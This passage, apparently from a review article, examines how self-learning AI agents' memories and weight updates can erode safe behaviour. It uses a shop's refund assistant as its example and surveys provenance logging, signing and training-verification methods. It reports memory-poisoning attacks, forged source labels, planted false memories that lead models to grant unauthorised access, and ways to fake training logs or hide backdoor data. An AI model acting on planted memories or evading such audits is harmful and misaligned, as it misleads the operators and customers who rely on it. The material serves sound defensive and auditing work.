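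Tallam makes the same point about companies in regulated industries. A certificate of compliance issued at deployment gives little assurance if the agent can later change what determines its decisions. This can happen without any change to the weights, as it did when the coding agent gained memories of ordinary work and then refused far fewer malicious requests.

Test results can also go out of date for tasks that the agent hasn't practised. Chen and colleagues at Mila and Google DeepMind had GEPA learn instructions for querying two databases, then tested it on a third that it hadn't yet worked on. Accuracy on the third database fell an average of 3.0 points below its starting level. Another method in their study, Meta-Harness, accepts an edit only when it improves accuracy on the kind of task the agent is currently doing, so this check can't detect lost accuracy on other kinds.

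In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses in a simulated trading benchmark called EvoPathBench. An agent practised in one type of market, took a test, practised in three other types, and took the first test again. With SkillOpt, a method that rewrites a document of trading skills, the score fell in 20.8% of runs, by an average of 5.6 points on the benchmark's scale. The score of a control agent that stored nothing fell more often, in 23.6% of runs, but by an average of 3.1 points. In the worst tenth of runs, the average loss was 12.7 points for SkillOpt and 7.5 for the control.

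The control result shows that scores can drop between tests even when nothing in the system has changed, so a single lower score doesn't prove that an update did harm. A single unchanged score doesn't prove much either, because most SkillOpt runs showed no loss and the serious damage was in a minority of runs.

Weight updates also make earlier safety tests unreliable. AI Engineer cites a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on harmless data made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 respond less safely to harmful requests. These models are old and each was adapted only once, but the result fits the later findings on self-training. A customer who makes an adapter shouldn't assume that the developer's safety results still apply.

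Retesting everything after each new note would take a lot of work. Tallam recommends keeping a profile of the agent's original behaviour, comparing later versions with it at intervals, and raising an alert when the total deviation becomes too large. If the shop instead compared each night's results with the previous night's and accepted any one-point drop, it could lose thirty points in a month without an alert.

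### A two-by-two test

The manager can separate the effects of the notes and the adapter by running four versions of the assistant on the same requests. Suppose she writes 100 requests for refunds that the shop's policy doesn't allow and counts how many each version refuses. The table shows invented refusal rates, each labeled Y with two digits. The first digit is 0 for the old weights and 1 for the new ones (the model with the June adapter attached). The second is 0 with memory off and 1 with memory on.

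| | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | Y00 = 99% | Y01 = 80% |
| New weights | Y10 = 95% | Y11 = 60% |

Memory alone costs 19 points, and the new weights alone cost 4. If the two effects simply added up, the assistant with both would still refuse 76% of the requests. It refuses only 60%, so the combination costs a further 16 points. Statisticians call this extra effect an interaction:

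(Y11 − Y10) − (Y01 − Y00) = (60 − 95) − (80 − 99) = −16

A vendor who tests the adapter with an empty store sees 95%, and a shop that tested its notes before June saw 80%, so neither would discover that customers get 60%.

The manager can also use the table to choose a repair. Switching off memory raises refusals by 35 points, from 60% to 95%, while detaching the adapter raises them by 20, from 60% to 80%. These gains add up to 55 points, more than the 39 the assistant lost, because either repair removes the 16-point interaction and the sum counts it twice. Memory's share of the damage therefore has no single correct value. The manager still knows that switching off memory recovers more, and she can then switch off notes in batches to find the ones responsible.

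The size and even the direction of an interaction depend on the scale. Out of 100 requests, the system wrongly grants 1 refund with neither memory nor the adapter, 20 with memory alone, 5 with the adapter alone and 40 with both. Memory alone multiplies the mistakes by 20 and the adapter alone multiplies them by 5. Measured in ratios, the combination does less damage than these separate effects would suggest, since it produces 40 mistakes rather than 100. Percentage points make more sense for the shop, because each wrongly granted refund costs money however rare such refunds used to be.

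Chance is a bigger problem here than in a simple before-and-after test, because the interaction combines the errors of four measurements. With 100 requests per version, and assuming chance affects each answer independently, the 95% margin of error on the 16-point interaction is about 13 points either way. With the fifty complaints the manager used earlier, it would be about 19 points, so the data would be consistent with no interaction. With 400 requests, it would be about 7 points.

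The comparison is fair only if everything else stays the same. When memory is on, both versions must use the same saved copy of the store, and the software must not write new notes during the test. Adding neutral text of equal length, a control used by Zhao and colleagues, would help separate the effect of the notes' content from the effect of a longer prompt. The old weights must also be available. That is easy with an adapter, but after a full weight update, the vendor must have kept the earlier checkpoint.

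Even a careful test shows only what the notes do now. If the adapter led the assistant to behave in ways that produced new notes, the test attributes the effect of those notes to memory. The manager would need the notes' lineage to find out where they came from.

Tallam's four versions form the same kind of grid, with the self-description in place of the weights. Memory alone raised the decisive-style score by 3.4 points, and the edited self-description alone raised it by 5.0. Together they also raised it by 5.0, because the edited self-description alone had already brought the score to its maximum of 7. The 68% is therefore the effect of memory alone divided by the effect of both together, not the share of the edit that remained in the agent.

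### How far benchmarks separate the causes

Most current benchmarks cover only the top row of such a grid. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared each system's reward when it kept its experience with its reward when it faced every problem afresh. They then divided the difference by the room for improvement:

gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

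A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. Measuring the gain this way avoids crediting a strong model for abilities it already had. The tasks also contain patterns a model couldn't know in advance. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names and mixed price formats, and the database changes halfway through.

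Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with its full history kept in the context. It gained 18.2% when it had to maintain its own notes. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. Most of their results support this, but with GPT-5.4, the memory system Mem0 gained 20.2% and full context 20.1%, a difference far smaller than the margins of error. Part of the gain on the database task arose because the system without experience often scored zero, and a weak control like this can make learning look more impressive.

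Lin and colleagues tested a learning agent on tasks kept out of the learning process. They compared it with an agent that never stored anything, and with itself after they switched off access to its stored memories or skills. If stored experience caused an improvement, the improvement should appear in both comparisons.

SkillBoost, a method that writes and revises skill documents, passed this check. It beat the non-learning agent by 1.597 points in markets similar to those it had practised in, and its stored skills added 1.238 points across the held-out tests. SkillOpt also beat the non-learning agent in similar markets, by 0.763 points, but switching off its skills made almost no difference overall (−0.032). In markets that differed more from its practice, it scored 0.273 points below the non-learning agent. SkillOpt would have looked like a successful learner if judged only by its final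 score in similar markets.

Lin and colleagues also came close to making the comparison between notes and training that earlier experiments lacked. They gave skills written by a large model, Qwen3.8-Max, to three smaller frozen models, and separately fine-tuned the same smaller models on records of the large model's work. The figures show the change from each model's original score.

| What the smaller model received | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-27B |
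|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +0.14 | +0.11 | +2.19 |
| SkillBoost's skills, weights unchanged | +0.27 | +0.03 | +1.96 |
| SkillOpt's skills, weights unchanged | +0.19 | −0.02 | +0.46 |

The better set of skills produced gains broadly similar to those from training, which is good evidence that written experience can sometimes replace a weight update. Three models and one trading benchmark aren't enough to show when it can. The comparison also doesn't include a fine-tuned model that was given the skills. If a 27B model with both gained about 4 points, it would have learned different things from the skills and the training. A gain of about 2 would suggest that it had learned much the same thing from each.

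*Continual Learning Exam* defines learning as a change to the weights, the stored state, or both, but keeps the weights fixed in all 17 configurations it tests. The table shows which versions the other three benchmarks cover.

| Benchmark | Old weights, memory off | Old weights, memory on | New weights, memory off | New weights, memory on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual Learning Bench (Asawa and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
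| EvoLink-Bench (Chen, Lu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EvoPathBench (Lin and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | In the fine-tuning comparison | No |

None of them reports results for new weights together with memory, which is what the kitchen shop has been running since June.

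## What must be recorded about a stored memory?

When the kitchen shop's manager opens the memory store in July, she finds the line "offering a refund early earns good ratings." She needs the lesson's provenance and an audit trail of its use to find out which chats it came from, whether anyone approved it, and how many customers it has affected. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing in agents, argues that a memory's origin, updates, retrievals, validity and later influence should stay open to inspection.

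### The life of a memory

| Step | What the audit trail needs | What the manager can then find out |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The exact text, the source chats, the software and model version that wrote it, any approval | Where did the lesson come from? |
| Summarise | The original items, the summary, and the passages behind each claim in it | What did the summary leave out? |
| Merge | Every entry that went in, the result, and which entries it replaced | How many separate sources are there, and can she restore the old entries? |
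| Retrieve | The chat, the time, and the version of the lesson supplied | Which conversations had the lesson in context? |
| Act | The refund offered or paid, with the identifiers of all memories in context | Which refunds should she review? |
| Expire | The time, the reason, who removed the lesson, and any surviving items made from it | Is it really gone? |

Without the retrieval entries, the manager would have to review every refund since March. *Always-On Agents* recommends that every action include identifiers of the memories behind it, so that a bad memory can be traced to a limited list of decisions to repair. Few systems seem to support this. Of the 435 works in the survey's collection, 269 deal with retrieving memories, 88 with auditing them and only 27 with any kind of rollback.

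The retrieval entry needs a version number because the text can change. If someone rewrites the lesson in May as "offer a refund early if the customer is owed one," the manager could not tell from a log that names only "lesson 17" which wording the model received in a particular chat.

### A full record for the refund lesson

*Always-On Agents* describes a memory record with eight fields: the content, what the memory may authorise, whom and what it covers, whether anyone may revise it, where it came from, which decisions it influenced, what kind of item it is (evidence, preference, policy, skill or commitment), and the time. According to the survey, most memory systems explicitly represent only the content.

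The table adapts these fields to the March lesson, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and version | Lesson 17, version 1 |
| Text | "Offering a refund early earns good ratings." |
| Author | The shop's lesson-writing software, running on the vendor's model; nobody approved it |
| Time | Written on 16 March, from chats held between 1 and 14 March |
| Source episodes | Chats 2041, 2077, 2103, 2118 and 2150 |
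| Evidence | The refund offer and the customer's rating in each chat; no check on whether the shop owed the refund |
| Parents | Five summaries, one for each chat |
| Scope | Complaints from any customer of the shop |
| Permitted use | Advice on how to reply; it can't authorise a refund |
| Status | Active; review due on 16 June |
| Later uses | Supplied in 1,260 chats by 30 June, 214 of which ended in a refund; the vendor's June training logs include 1,180 of these chats |

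This record would have shown in March that the lesson was weak. The software analyzed only well-rated chats, so it could not detect early refunds that earned poor ratings.

The author field needs care because the one who makes a claim often isn't the one who writes it down. If a customer mentions a nickel allergy and the model stores a note about it, the customer made the claim and the model wrote the note. If the model reads on a web page that the shop accepts returns for 60 days, the claim comes from the page. The model may also store its own inference. All three notes could look alike in the memory store, though the manager should trust them to different degrees.

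### How summaries lose their sources

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, write that when software stores everything as plain text, the agent may merge statements from different sources or treat several mentions of one thing as separate things. They call this provenance-role collapse. In their example, someone asks how many screenplays Joanna has written. The stored text includes mentions of a first screenplay, a later project and a recent work, and an agent that can't tell which mentions refer to the same screenplay may count it several times.

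*Always-On Agents* adopts the term and observes that provenance is usually the first thing lost when software condenses memories. Many episodes with known sources become one summary with no recorded source, which the survey calls corroboration laundering. The software then can't distinguish a claim that five people made from a claim that one person made and five summaries repeated.

For example, on 4 March one customer writes to a shop, "I was about to leave one star until you offered the refund." The shop's software summarises that chat, then summarises the day's 40 chats in the evening and the whole week on Sunday. All three summaries contain the claim that early refunds prevent bad reviews. A merging step then combines the three matching entries and records "support: 3", although all three come from one customer.

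The error can make a weak claim look strong. Suppose the manager initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true, and a customer is twice as likely to make such a remark if the claim is true as if it is false. One remark moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%, which is the correct figure here because she has only one remark. Three independent remarks would move the odds to 8:1 (2 × 2 × 2), or 89%.

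Software can also lose or inflate the support count by accident. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports two such faults in a memory system that its developers were turning into a product. The merging step rebuilt each entry from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any others, including the support count. When the language model named the same entry twice in one merge, the software counted it twice. The developers now check that each merge leaves total support unchanged.

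That check would not catch the kitchen shop's mistake, since 1 + 1 + 1 does equal 3. The merging step has to combine the lists of sources and remove repeats, which leaves one chat.

The record must also list the right sources. In *Forget the Lineage* (2026), every item the agent writes has parents, the earlier items it was made from. For example, Alice tells an agent her new door code on Monday. The agent writes a summary of the day and a note that Alice has a new code, and on Tuesday it uses the summary to write a weekly profile. All of Monday's messages are parents of both the summary and the note. Anyone who wants to erase the code needs these links to find every text that might contain it.

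Parents, however, are too broad for counting confirmations. The shop's daily summary draws on 40 chats, and 39 of them have nothing to do with bad reviews. The record therefore also needs an evidence field that points to the passages supporting the claim. MEMIR, a memory system by Jin and colleagues, requires every stored claim to link to at least one passage of original text.

MEMIR averaged 48.26 out of 100 on BEAM-100K, a test with 400 questions about long conversations, against 40.68 for the next best system. On another test, it did worse than some other systems on questions that required combining several facts. MEMIR also searches and ranks memories differently, so these comparisons don't show how much the source links contributed.

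Even separate passages may not be independent. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on medical evidence, distinguishes between an exact repeat, another publication from the same study, and a new study. Another publication can add detail but not a second confirmation, and a new study counts only if its result applies to the claim. For the shop, a second complaint from the same customer resembles another publication from the same study. A new customer's rating is fresh evidence, even if the lesson prompted the refund offer. But if the assistant repeats the lesson in a handover note and the software later summarises that note, the summary is not fresh evidence, because it came from the lesson itself.

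It would be unwise to rely on the language model to count independent sources. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites earlier research in which models identified that reports shared a source but didn't necessarily account for it. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) instead uses a fixed rule that gives credit only when two reports' chains of sources don't overlap. The system correctly gave no extra credit in eight control cases where none was deserved, including one with a shared original source.

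### Can source labels prevent harm?

A record is useful to an auditor even if the agent never sees it. It can also make the agent behave better, depending on its form.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built 350 pairs of customer-service histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came only from a source such as a tool, an outside document or the assistant itself. The researchers tested seven methods of writing memories on each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories gave a claim more authority than its source justified, for example by turning a third party's report into a fact about the user. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it stored none of the 350 claims from the weaker sources.

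The overall rate of 17.8% understates the problem because the memory writers left out 74% of these claims. When the researchers told a simple memory writer to keep the claim, its error rate rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker's identity, any uncertainty and any endorsement lowered the rate to 9.9%.

Zhan and colleagues then gave the memories directly to seven models that could take actions such as changing a user's details. The table shows how often the models took an action that the source didn't authorise, and how often they correctly completed the same action when the user had authorised it.

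| What the model received | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with its source named in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with both | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The general warning made the models less likely to act in either case, while the authority label let them distinguish the two. These labels were correct by design, but labels in a real system may be wrong, so the researchers also tested a complete system that assigned its own labels. A model identified the message behind each memory, and fixed rules turned the speaker's role into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 out of 350 to none, while completed tasks went from 139 to 140. That test used one combination of models, chosen because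 it did well on a smaller set.

In a small set of constructed tests, Kwon (2026, *Manufactured Confidence*) planted a false, tentative remark that an employee had been promoted to administrator. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, rewrote it as a plain fact every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did. With the mem0 version in memory, five models wrongly granted 72% of the access requests, which was every request the false promotion would have covered. Adding the word "unverified" reduced this to 28–52%, depending on the model.

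Kwon found that naming the source in the text usually made little difference, while tentative wording such as "probably" made a large one. This fits Zhan and colleagues' modest result for sources named in the text. Zhan and colleagues' stronger labels specified what a memory could authorise, which is more useful to a model than a vague caution, and most of their models were newer. Even so, their GPT-5.4 mini took 33.1% of the unauthorised actions when it had the label but no source in the text. For anything costly, the shop should have ordinary software check the permitted-use field and block any refund the memory can't authorise, whatever the model decides.

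Giving the models a second source to check helped most in Kwon's tests. Three of them made no wrong grants when they could check a staff directory, and they still approved legitimate requests. The test directory was always correct, whereas real ones contain errors. Even so, the refund assistant should look up the order and the returns policy before it pays anyone, rather than rely on memory alone.

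Other experiments planted several memories and measured how often the attack succeeded. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) analyses 2,520 runs in which planted material was meant to make an agent leak data later. The runs covered nine models, each tested with no defence and with six defences, and 76.2% of the runs ended in a leak. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), software scored memories to decide which ones a small agent should keep. Attacks succeeded about 80% of the time when the score left out a memory's source, but none succeeded when the score included it, with 2 to 15 planted entries. When the attacker forged the source so that an entry seemed to be the agent's own work, the success rate rose to 30% with 15 entries.

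A source label protects the agent only if an attacker can't get a more trusted label for the same content. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports the objection that an untrusted claim can be recorded as coming from a trusted source when the agent summarises it or a trusted tool repeats it. A summary of an untrusted web page should keep the page's label, even though the agent wrote the summary.

### Logs that reveal tampering

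Suppose the shop suspects that someone edited the lesson's record after the refunds doubled. An append-only log makes such edits harder because software can add entries but can't change old ones. To correct a mistake, the software adds a new entry and leaves the mistaken one in place.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one letter of the data produces a different code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

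hash of entry 3 = H(content of entry 3 + hash of entry 2)

If someone changes entry 2 in July, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. Anyone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so somebody outside the shop should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash. *MutMem* (2026) points out that this problem is older than agent memory. Crosby and Wallach had described logs whose signed hashes let outsiders check the history without trusting whoever keeps it.

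*MemLineage* (2026) applies a related structure, a Merkle tree, to agent memory. The tree combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash covers the whole log. An auditor can then confirm that an entry belongs to the log without a full copy of it. For a million entries, this check needs about 20 hashes.

A snapshot is a complete copy of the memory store at one moment, and the manager needs one for her two-by-two test. *Mi-Memory* (2026), a technical report by the builders of a memory system for phones, cars and homes, describes a lightweight version that keeps memories as text files in Git, a tool programmers use to track changes. Staff can compare any two saved versions line by line. A snapshot doesn't record which chats used a memory, so it can't replace a log of retrievals.

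Different companies also need a common way to describe where data came from. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published PROV-DM, a general model that connects entities (such as chats and lessons), activities (such as summarising) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). The refund lesson is an entity that the writing activity generated from five summaries, and the shop's software is the agent. If the shop and the vendor both used PROV-DM, the vendor could trace the lesson back to the chats behind those summaries. PROV-DM doesn't check that the recorded links are correct.

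### What an unaltered record does not prove

None of these methods can establish that a memory is true. Wright (2025), in *On Immutable Memory Systems for Artificial Agents*, proposes hashing each memory together with its source, time and signature, which is a sensible way to stop anyone from quietly replacing the source. But Wright also claims that agents built this way "cannot hallucinate", which doesn't follow, because a false claim can have a valid hash too. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) is more careful, proving that its memory system can always lead back to the original observations under certain conditions and noting that this holds whether or not the summaries are true.

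A correct source can also be out of date. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) considers a case where an agent derives a memory from a record and someone later replaces that record. The link to the old record stays accurate, but the memory no longer matches the current record. Kwon found the same weakness without any attacker. When an employee lost administrator rights in a session that never reached the memory product, the model still granted most of the test requests. The shop therefore needs to record a review date for the lesson as well as its source.

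An intact log may also be incomplete. If the software never wrote an entry for a retrieval, the hashes of the other entries will still match. Links between memories can be missing too. *MemLineage* infers which earlier memories shaped a new one, and its protection depends on identifying them correctly.

A lesson's influence on a reply is the hardest thing to establish. A retrieval entry proves that the software supplied the lesson in a chat, but the model might have offered the refund anyway. To test this, the vendor could rerun the chat 20 times with the lesson and 20 times without it, keeping everything else the same. If the assistant offered a refund in 16 runs with the lesson and 5 without it, the lesson probably made a difference. The manager would then know how the lesson affects such chats in general, but she still couldn't be certain that it caused the one refund in March.

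### Does full logging cost too much?

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* says that tracking provenance takes more resources as a memory store grows. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that even small log entries add up to long chains when many agents pass work to one another. It suggests grouping old entries under a single hash so that checks take fewer resources, while keeping the original log.

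The cost of a full record depends heavily on what it includes. Suppose the kitchen shop handles 500 chats a day, retrieves five memories in each, and writes a 200-byte entry for every retrieval. That is 500 kilobytes a day, or about 180 megabytes a year, which costs almost nothing to store. Saving the model's entire context for each reply instead, with ten replies per chat and 40 kilobytes per copy, would take 200 megabytes a day. A service with 10 million chats a day would need about 10 gigabytes a day for the short entries and 4 terabytes a day for the full copies. The short entries are affordable at either scale, and full copies could be kept only for a sample of chats and for those that end in a payment.

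Privacy is a better reason to limit logging. A log that copies every chat creates a second collection of customers' complaints, addresses and payment problems that someone could steal or misuse. The shop can reduce this risk by logging chat identifiers and keeping the chats in one protected place. The identifiers still reveal something, since a list of the chats that retrieved the refund lesson also shows who complained.

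Replacing the text with a plain hash isn't always safe either. Alice's door code has five digits, so anyone who knows the wording of her message could hash all 100,000 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the message before hashing it prevents this if the shop keeps the number secret. A permanent log also conflicts with requests for erasure.

The shop could reasonably keep identifiers, versions and retrievals for as long as it might need to revisit a refund, and delete the chat texts sooner. The manager could still find the 214 refunds that followed the lesson, but she could no longer reread the five chats from March to check whether those customers were owed refunds.

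## What must be recorded about a change to the weights, and can the record be checked?

The kitchen shop's manager can use the March lesson's record to trace it to five chats. The June adapter is only a file of several million numbers, so she needs a record that the vendor made during training to trace it.

A good record lets another engineer with the same data repeat the training and get almost the same adapter. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a basic version for any neural network. The record holds copies of the weights at regular intervals, a list of the data items used in each training step, signatures of those items, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The record for a self-learning system needs more fields, because an earlier version of the system produced much of its training data.

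### A full record for the June adapter

The details in this table are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parent checkpoint | The vendor's base model, version 4.2, with its hash; no earlier adapter |
| Training items | 9,600 chats from 16 March to 21 June, each with an identifier and a hash |
| Lineage of the items | The memories in context for each chat; 1,180 chats had lesson 17, version 1 |
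| Generating model | The same base model, with the shop's instructions and notes in its context |
| Selection and reward rule | Only chats that customers rated four or five stars out of five, all weighted equally |
| Treatment of notes | Software removed the retrieved notes from the training examples |
| Code and settings | Version of the training program, adapter size, learning rate, batches of 32 chats, three passes through the data |
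| Random seed and hardware | The number that fixed the order of the chats, the type of chip, the software libraries |
| Result | The adapter's hash, and a saved copy after every 100 of the 900 steps |
| Tests | With memory off, it refused 95 of 100 refund requests that the policy doesn't allow; no test with the shop's notes |
| Approver | The vendor's release manager, on 24 June; nobody at the shop |

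How the vendor treats notes in the training data affects what the adapter learns. If the vendor leaves the refund lesson in the 1,180 chats that had it in context, the adapter can learn to offer early refunds when such a note is present. If the vendor removes the lesson, training still rewards the refund offers but without the note in context, so the adapter can learn to make them unprompted, which is consolidation even though nobody at the vendor planned it. A record of how the vendor treated the notes would have given the manager good reason to suspect the adapter before she ran any tests.

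The selection rule can also produce a habit by itself. Suppose the assistant offered early refunds in 10% of all chats, and customers gave four or five stars to 90% of those chats but to 40% of the rest. Chats with early refunds would then make up 20% of the training set (0.09 out of 0.45), twice their share of all chats. A list of the training chats without the selection rule wouldn't show her why.

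### Tying the record to the file

An accurate record is no use if it belongs to a different adapter. A digital signature ties the two together in four steps:

1. The vendor's software calculates a hash of every file in the release, including the adapter and its record, and writes the hashes into a list, the manifest.
2. The vendor signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that nobody else has.
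3. The shop's software recalculates the hashes of the files it received and compares them with the manifest.
4. It then uses the vendor's public key to check that the vendor signed this manifest.

If someone changes a single weight on the way, step 3 fails. If they also rewrite the manifest to match, step 4 fails.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a ready-made tool for this in April 2025. The tool is a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, which says it handles models of any format or size and several types of key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the manifest as a list of file paths, each with its hash. The check described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* also requires the signer's claimed identity, so the shop can reject a valid signature from a stranger.

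A signed record, like an intact log, can be incomplete. If the vendor left 200 chats out of the record before signing it, the signature would still be valid.

An AI bill of materials lists a model's ingredients in a standard format that software can read. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began with ordinary software and now have entries for AI. An SPDX entry can link a model to the datasets its developer used for training and testing. A CycloneDX entry can include a model card, which covers the model's design, datasets, test results and known limits. Together, the two formats could hold much of the June record, though the vendor would probably have to add its own fields for the memories that were in the model's context when it wrote each reply.

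These formats don't make the entries trustworthy. In an Internet-Draft (a proposal anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force), Sharif points out that both describe a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. Sharif also notes that Sigstore signs model files but doesn't cover the provenance of training data. The vendor can put the bill of materials in the signed manifest, which would at least reveal later edits.

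The file a customer runs may not be the one the developer signed. Many people run quantised models, which store each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 repositories of the most downloaded models in GGUF, a popular quantised format, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None had a record complete enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion from it, partly because GGUF has no field for the software environment. By comparison, Debian's rebuild tests reproduced more than 96% of the packages in one release of the operating system.

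For four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings and then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor. Without those settings, an honest conversion can differ slightly from the auditor's copy, and a dishonest change can go unnoticed among those differences. In their tests, up to about 0.2% of the weights could change without detection. So if the vendor compresses the shop's model before serving it, the June record also needs the conversion settings.

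### Replaying the training

An auditor who doubts the list of chats can repeat part of the training. In proof-of-learning, the auditor loads one saved checkpoint, trains it on the listed chats with the recorded settings, and measures the distance between the result and the next saved checkpoint. That part of the training passes if the distance is below a set tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because chips and software libraries introduce small random differences, even with the same seed.

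These differences build up. Jia and colleagues measured them on an image classifier, using a scale on which 1 is the distance between two models trained separately from scratch. Repeating the run one step at a time gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run in one go, from the same starting weights and with the data in the same order, gave an error of 0.955, almost as large as the distance to an unrelated model. The auditor therefore has to check short stretches of the run, and the vendor has to save the checkpoints in between.

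Keeping copies of an adapter takes little storage. If each copy takes 50 megabytes, the nine copies from June take 450 megabytes, or about 1.4 gigabytes with the running averages that most training software also keeps and that are needed for a replay. Each copy of a full model with 70 billion weights would take about 140 gigabytes.

Replay also exposes data. An auditor who replays a random tenth of each of the three passes would see about 27% of the chats (1 − 0.9³), or about 2,600 customer conversations. Jia and colleagues let the prover publish only the items' signatures and reveal particular items when an auditor asks for them, which limits the exposure but doesn't remove it.

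The weights a model starts from need a record too. Jia and colleagues require a proof for those weights, and for any weights they were trained from, back to a random start. The chances of passing multiply along this chain. If an honest record passes 95% of the time, five honest generations all pass only 77% of the time. This is a drawback for a developer who trains each version on top of the last.

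### Faking a training log

Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a log would take at least as much computation as the training. A year later, several of the same researchers showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) that it could take far less. They started from a finished model, invented checkpoints that moved towards it in tiny, even steps, and declared a learning rate close to zero. When the auditor replays such a step, the weights hardly move, so the result is within the tolerance whatever data the log lists. The fake passed even when the auditor checked every step.

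Another attack exploited the fact that the original method, to save computation, replays only the largest steps in each pass through the data. A forger can therefore include a few large, genuine steps and invent the rest. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a provably robust version of the check without a better theory of how neural networks train.

The data list can also be false even when the steps are real. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes forgeability, in which someone replaces data items with others that produce almost the same updates. A vendor who wanted to hide the refund chats could in principle look for harmless chats that move the weights in nearly the same way, and list those instead.

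Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to block this by taking away the forger's control over the order of the data. The developer hashes every item, then hashes those hashes together with a short random number. The result is the seed that determines both the starting weights and the order of the items:

seed = H(H(item 1) + H(item 2) + … + H(last item) + random number)

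The plus signs mean joining the codes end to end. If the vendor changed one letter in one chat, the order of all 9,600 would change, so a forger can't pick items to suit a particular moment in the training.

Choi and colleagues also found a test of whether the model had seen the listed items that takes little compute. A language model fits a piece of text best just after training on it, and the advantage then fades, so the auditor can check whether the loss on each listed group of items drops at the right checkpoint. A sample of 1% of the items was enough to expose invented checkpoints.

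This test can't find chats that the vendor left off the list, because the auditor doesn't have them. A replay can find them, but only if it covers the stretch of training that used them. The June run has nine stretches of 100 steps. If the vendor hid extra chats in one of them, an auditor who replayed three at random would have a one-in-three chance of finding out. Choi and colleagues accept that their method can miss small additions and therefore can't yet detect a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.

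The seed also requires the complete dataset before training begins, so a developer must collect a large batch of data and finalize it first. This rules out reinforcement learning and systems that update their weights after each conversation, because their data doesn't all exist when training starts. An operator who wants auditable updates therefore has a good reason to train on three months of chats at once instead of learning continuously.

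### Newer ways to check

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the training software log every step. Each entry contains short fingerprints of the data used in that step and of the weights before and after it, and a signed hash chain links the entries. The software also replays a random selection of steps during training. An auditor who has the finished log, the model and the data can check whether a given item was used in training. The manager could request this check for each of the five March chats.

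Random replay is much better at catching large frauds than small ones. If the software replays 1% of steps, it has a 95% chance of checking at least one of 300 dishonest steps, but only about a 10% chance if there are ten. The practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't tamper with this program.

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid that assumption. They let one party prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs, which would suit a vendor that can't show customers' chats to an auditor. *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) apply these proofs to fine-tuning. Liu and Sharma think such proofs are usually too slow, and cite one method that takes up to a second per update for a network of 10 million weights. The June adapter may be no bigger than that,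 but every training step also runs through the far larger base model.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of proving a finished model's test scores. The developer first commits to the model, the auditor then picks test texts, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them. The work required doesn't depend on how long the training took, because the proof doesn't cover training. This would support the record's test results but not its list of chats.

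*PoLO* (2025) embeds a changing series of watermarks in the weights during training. Software detected the marks with 99% accuracy, but forging them took only 1.1 to 4 times the effort of honest training, and the low end of that range is hardly a deterrent. The marks are also only evidence that training work was done and don't show which data was used.

| Method | What a pass supports | Tested on | Reported cost |
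|---|---|---|---|
| Replay (Jia and colleagues) | The listed data produced the stretches that the auditor replayed | Image classifiers | Saved checkpoints, plus retraining of those stretches |
| Fixed order and memorisation (Choi and colleagues) | The model trained on most of the listed items, in the listed order | Language models of up to 1 billion weights | 1.3% of the training computation, plus any retraining |
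| Training log with random replay (Liu and Sharma) | The logged steps followed the stated procedure | Language models of up to 2 billion weights | At most 19% more time and 11% more memory |
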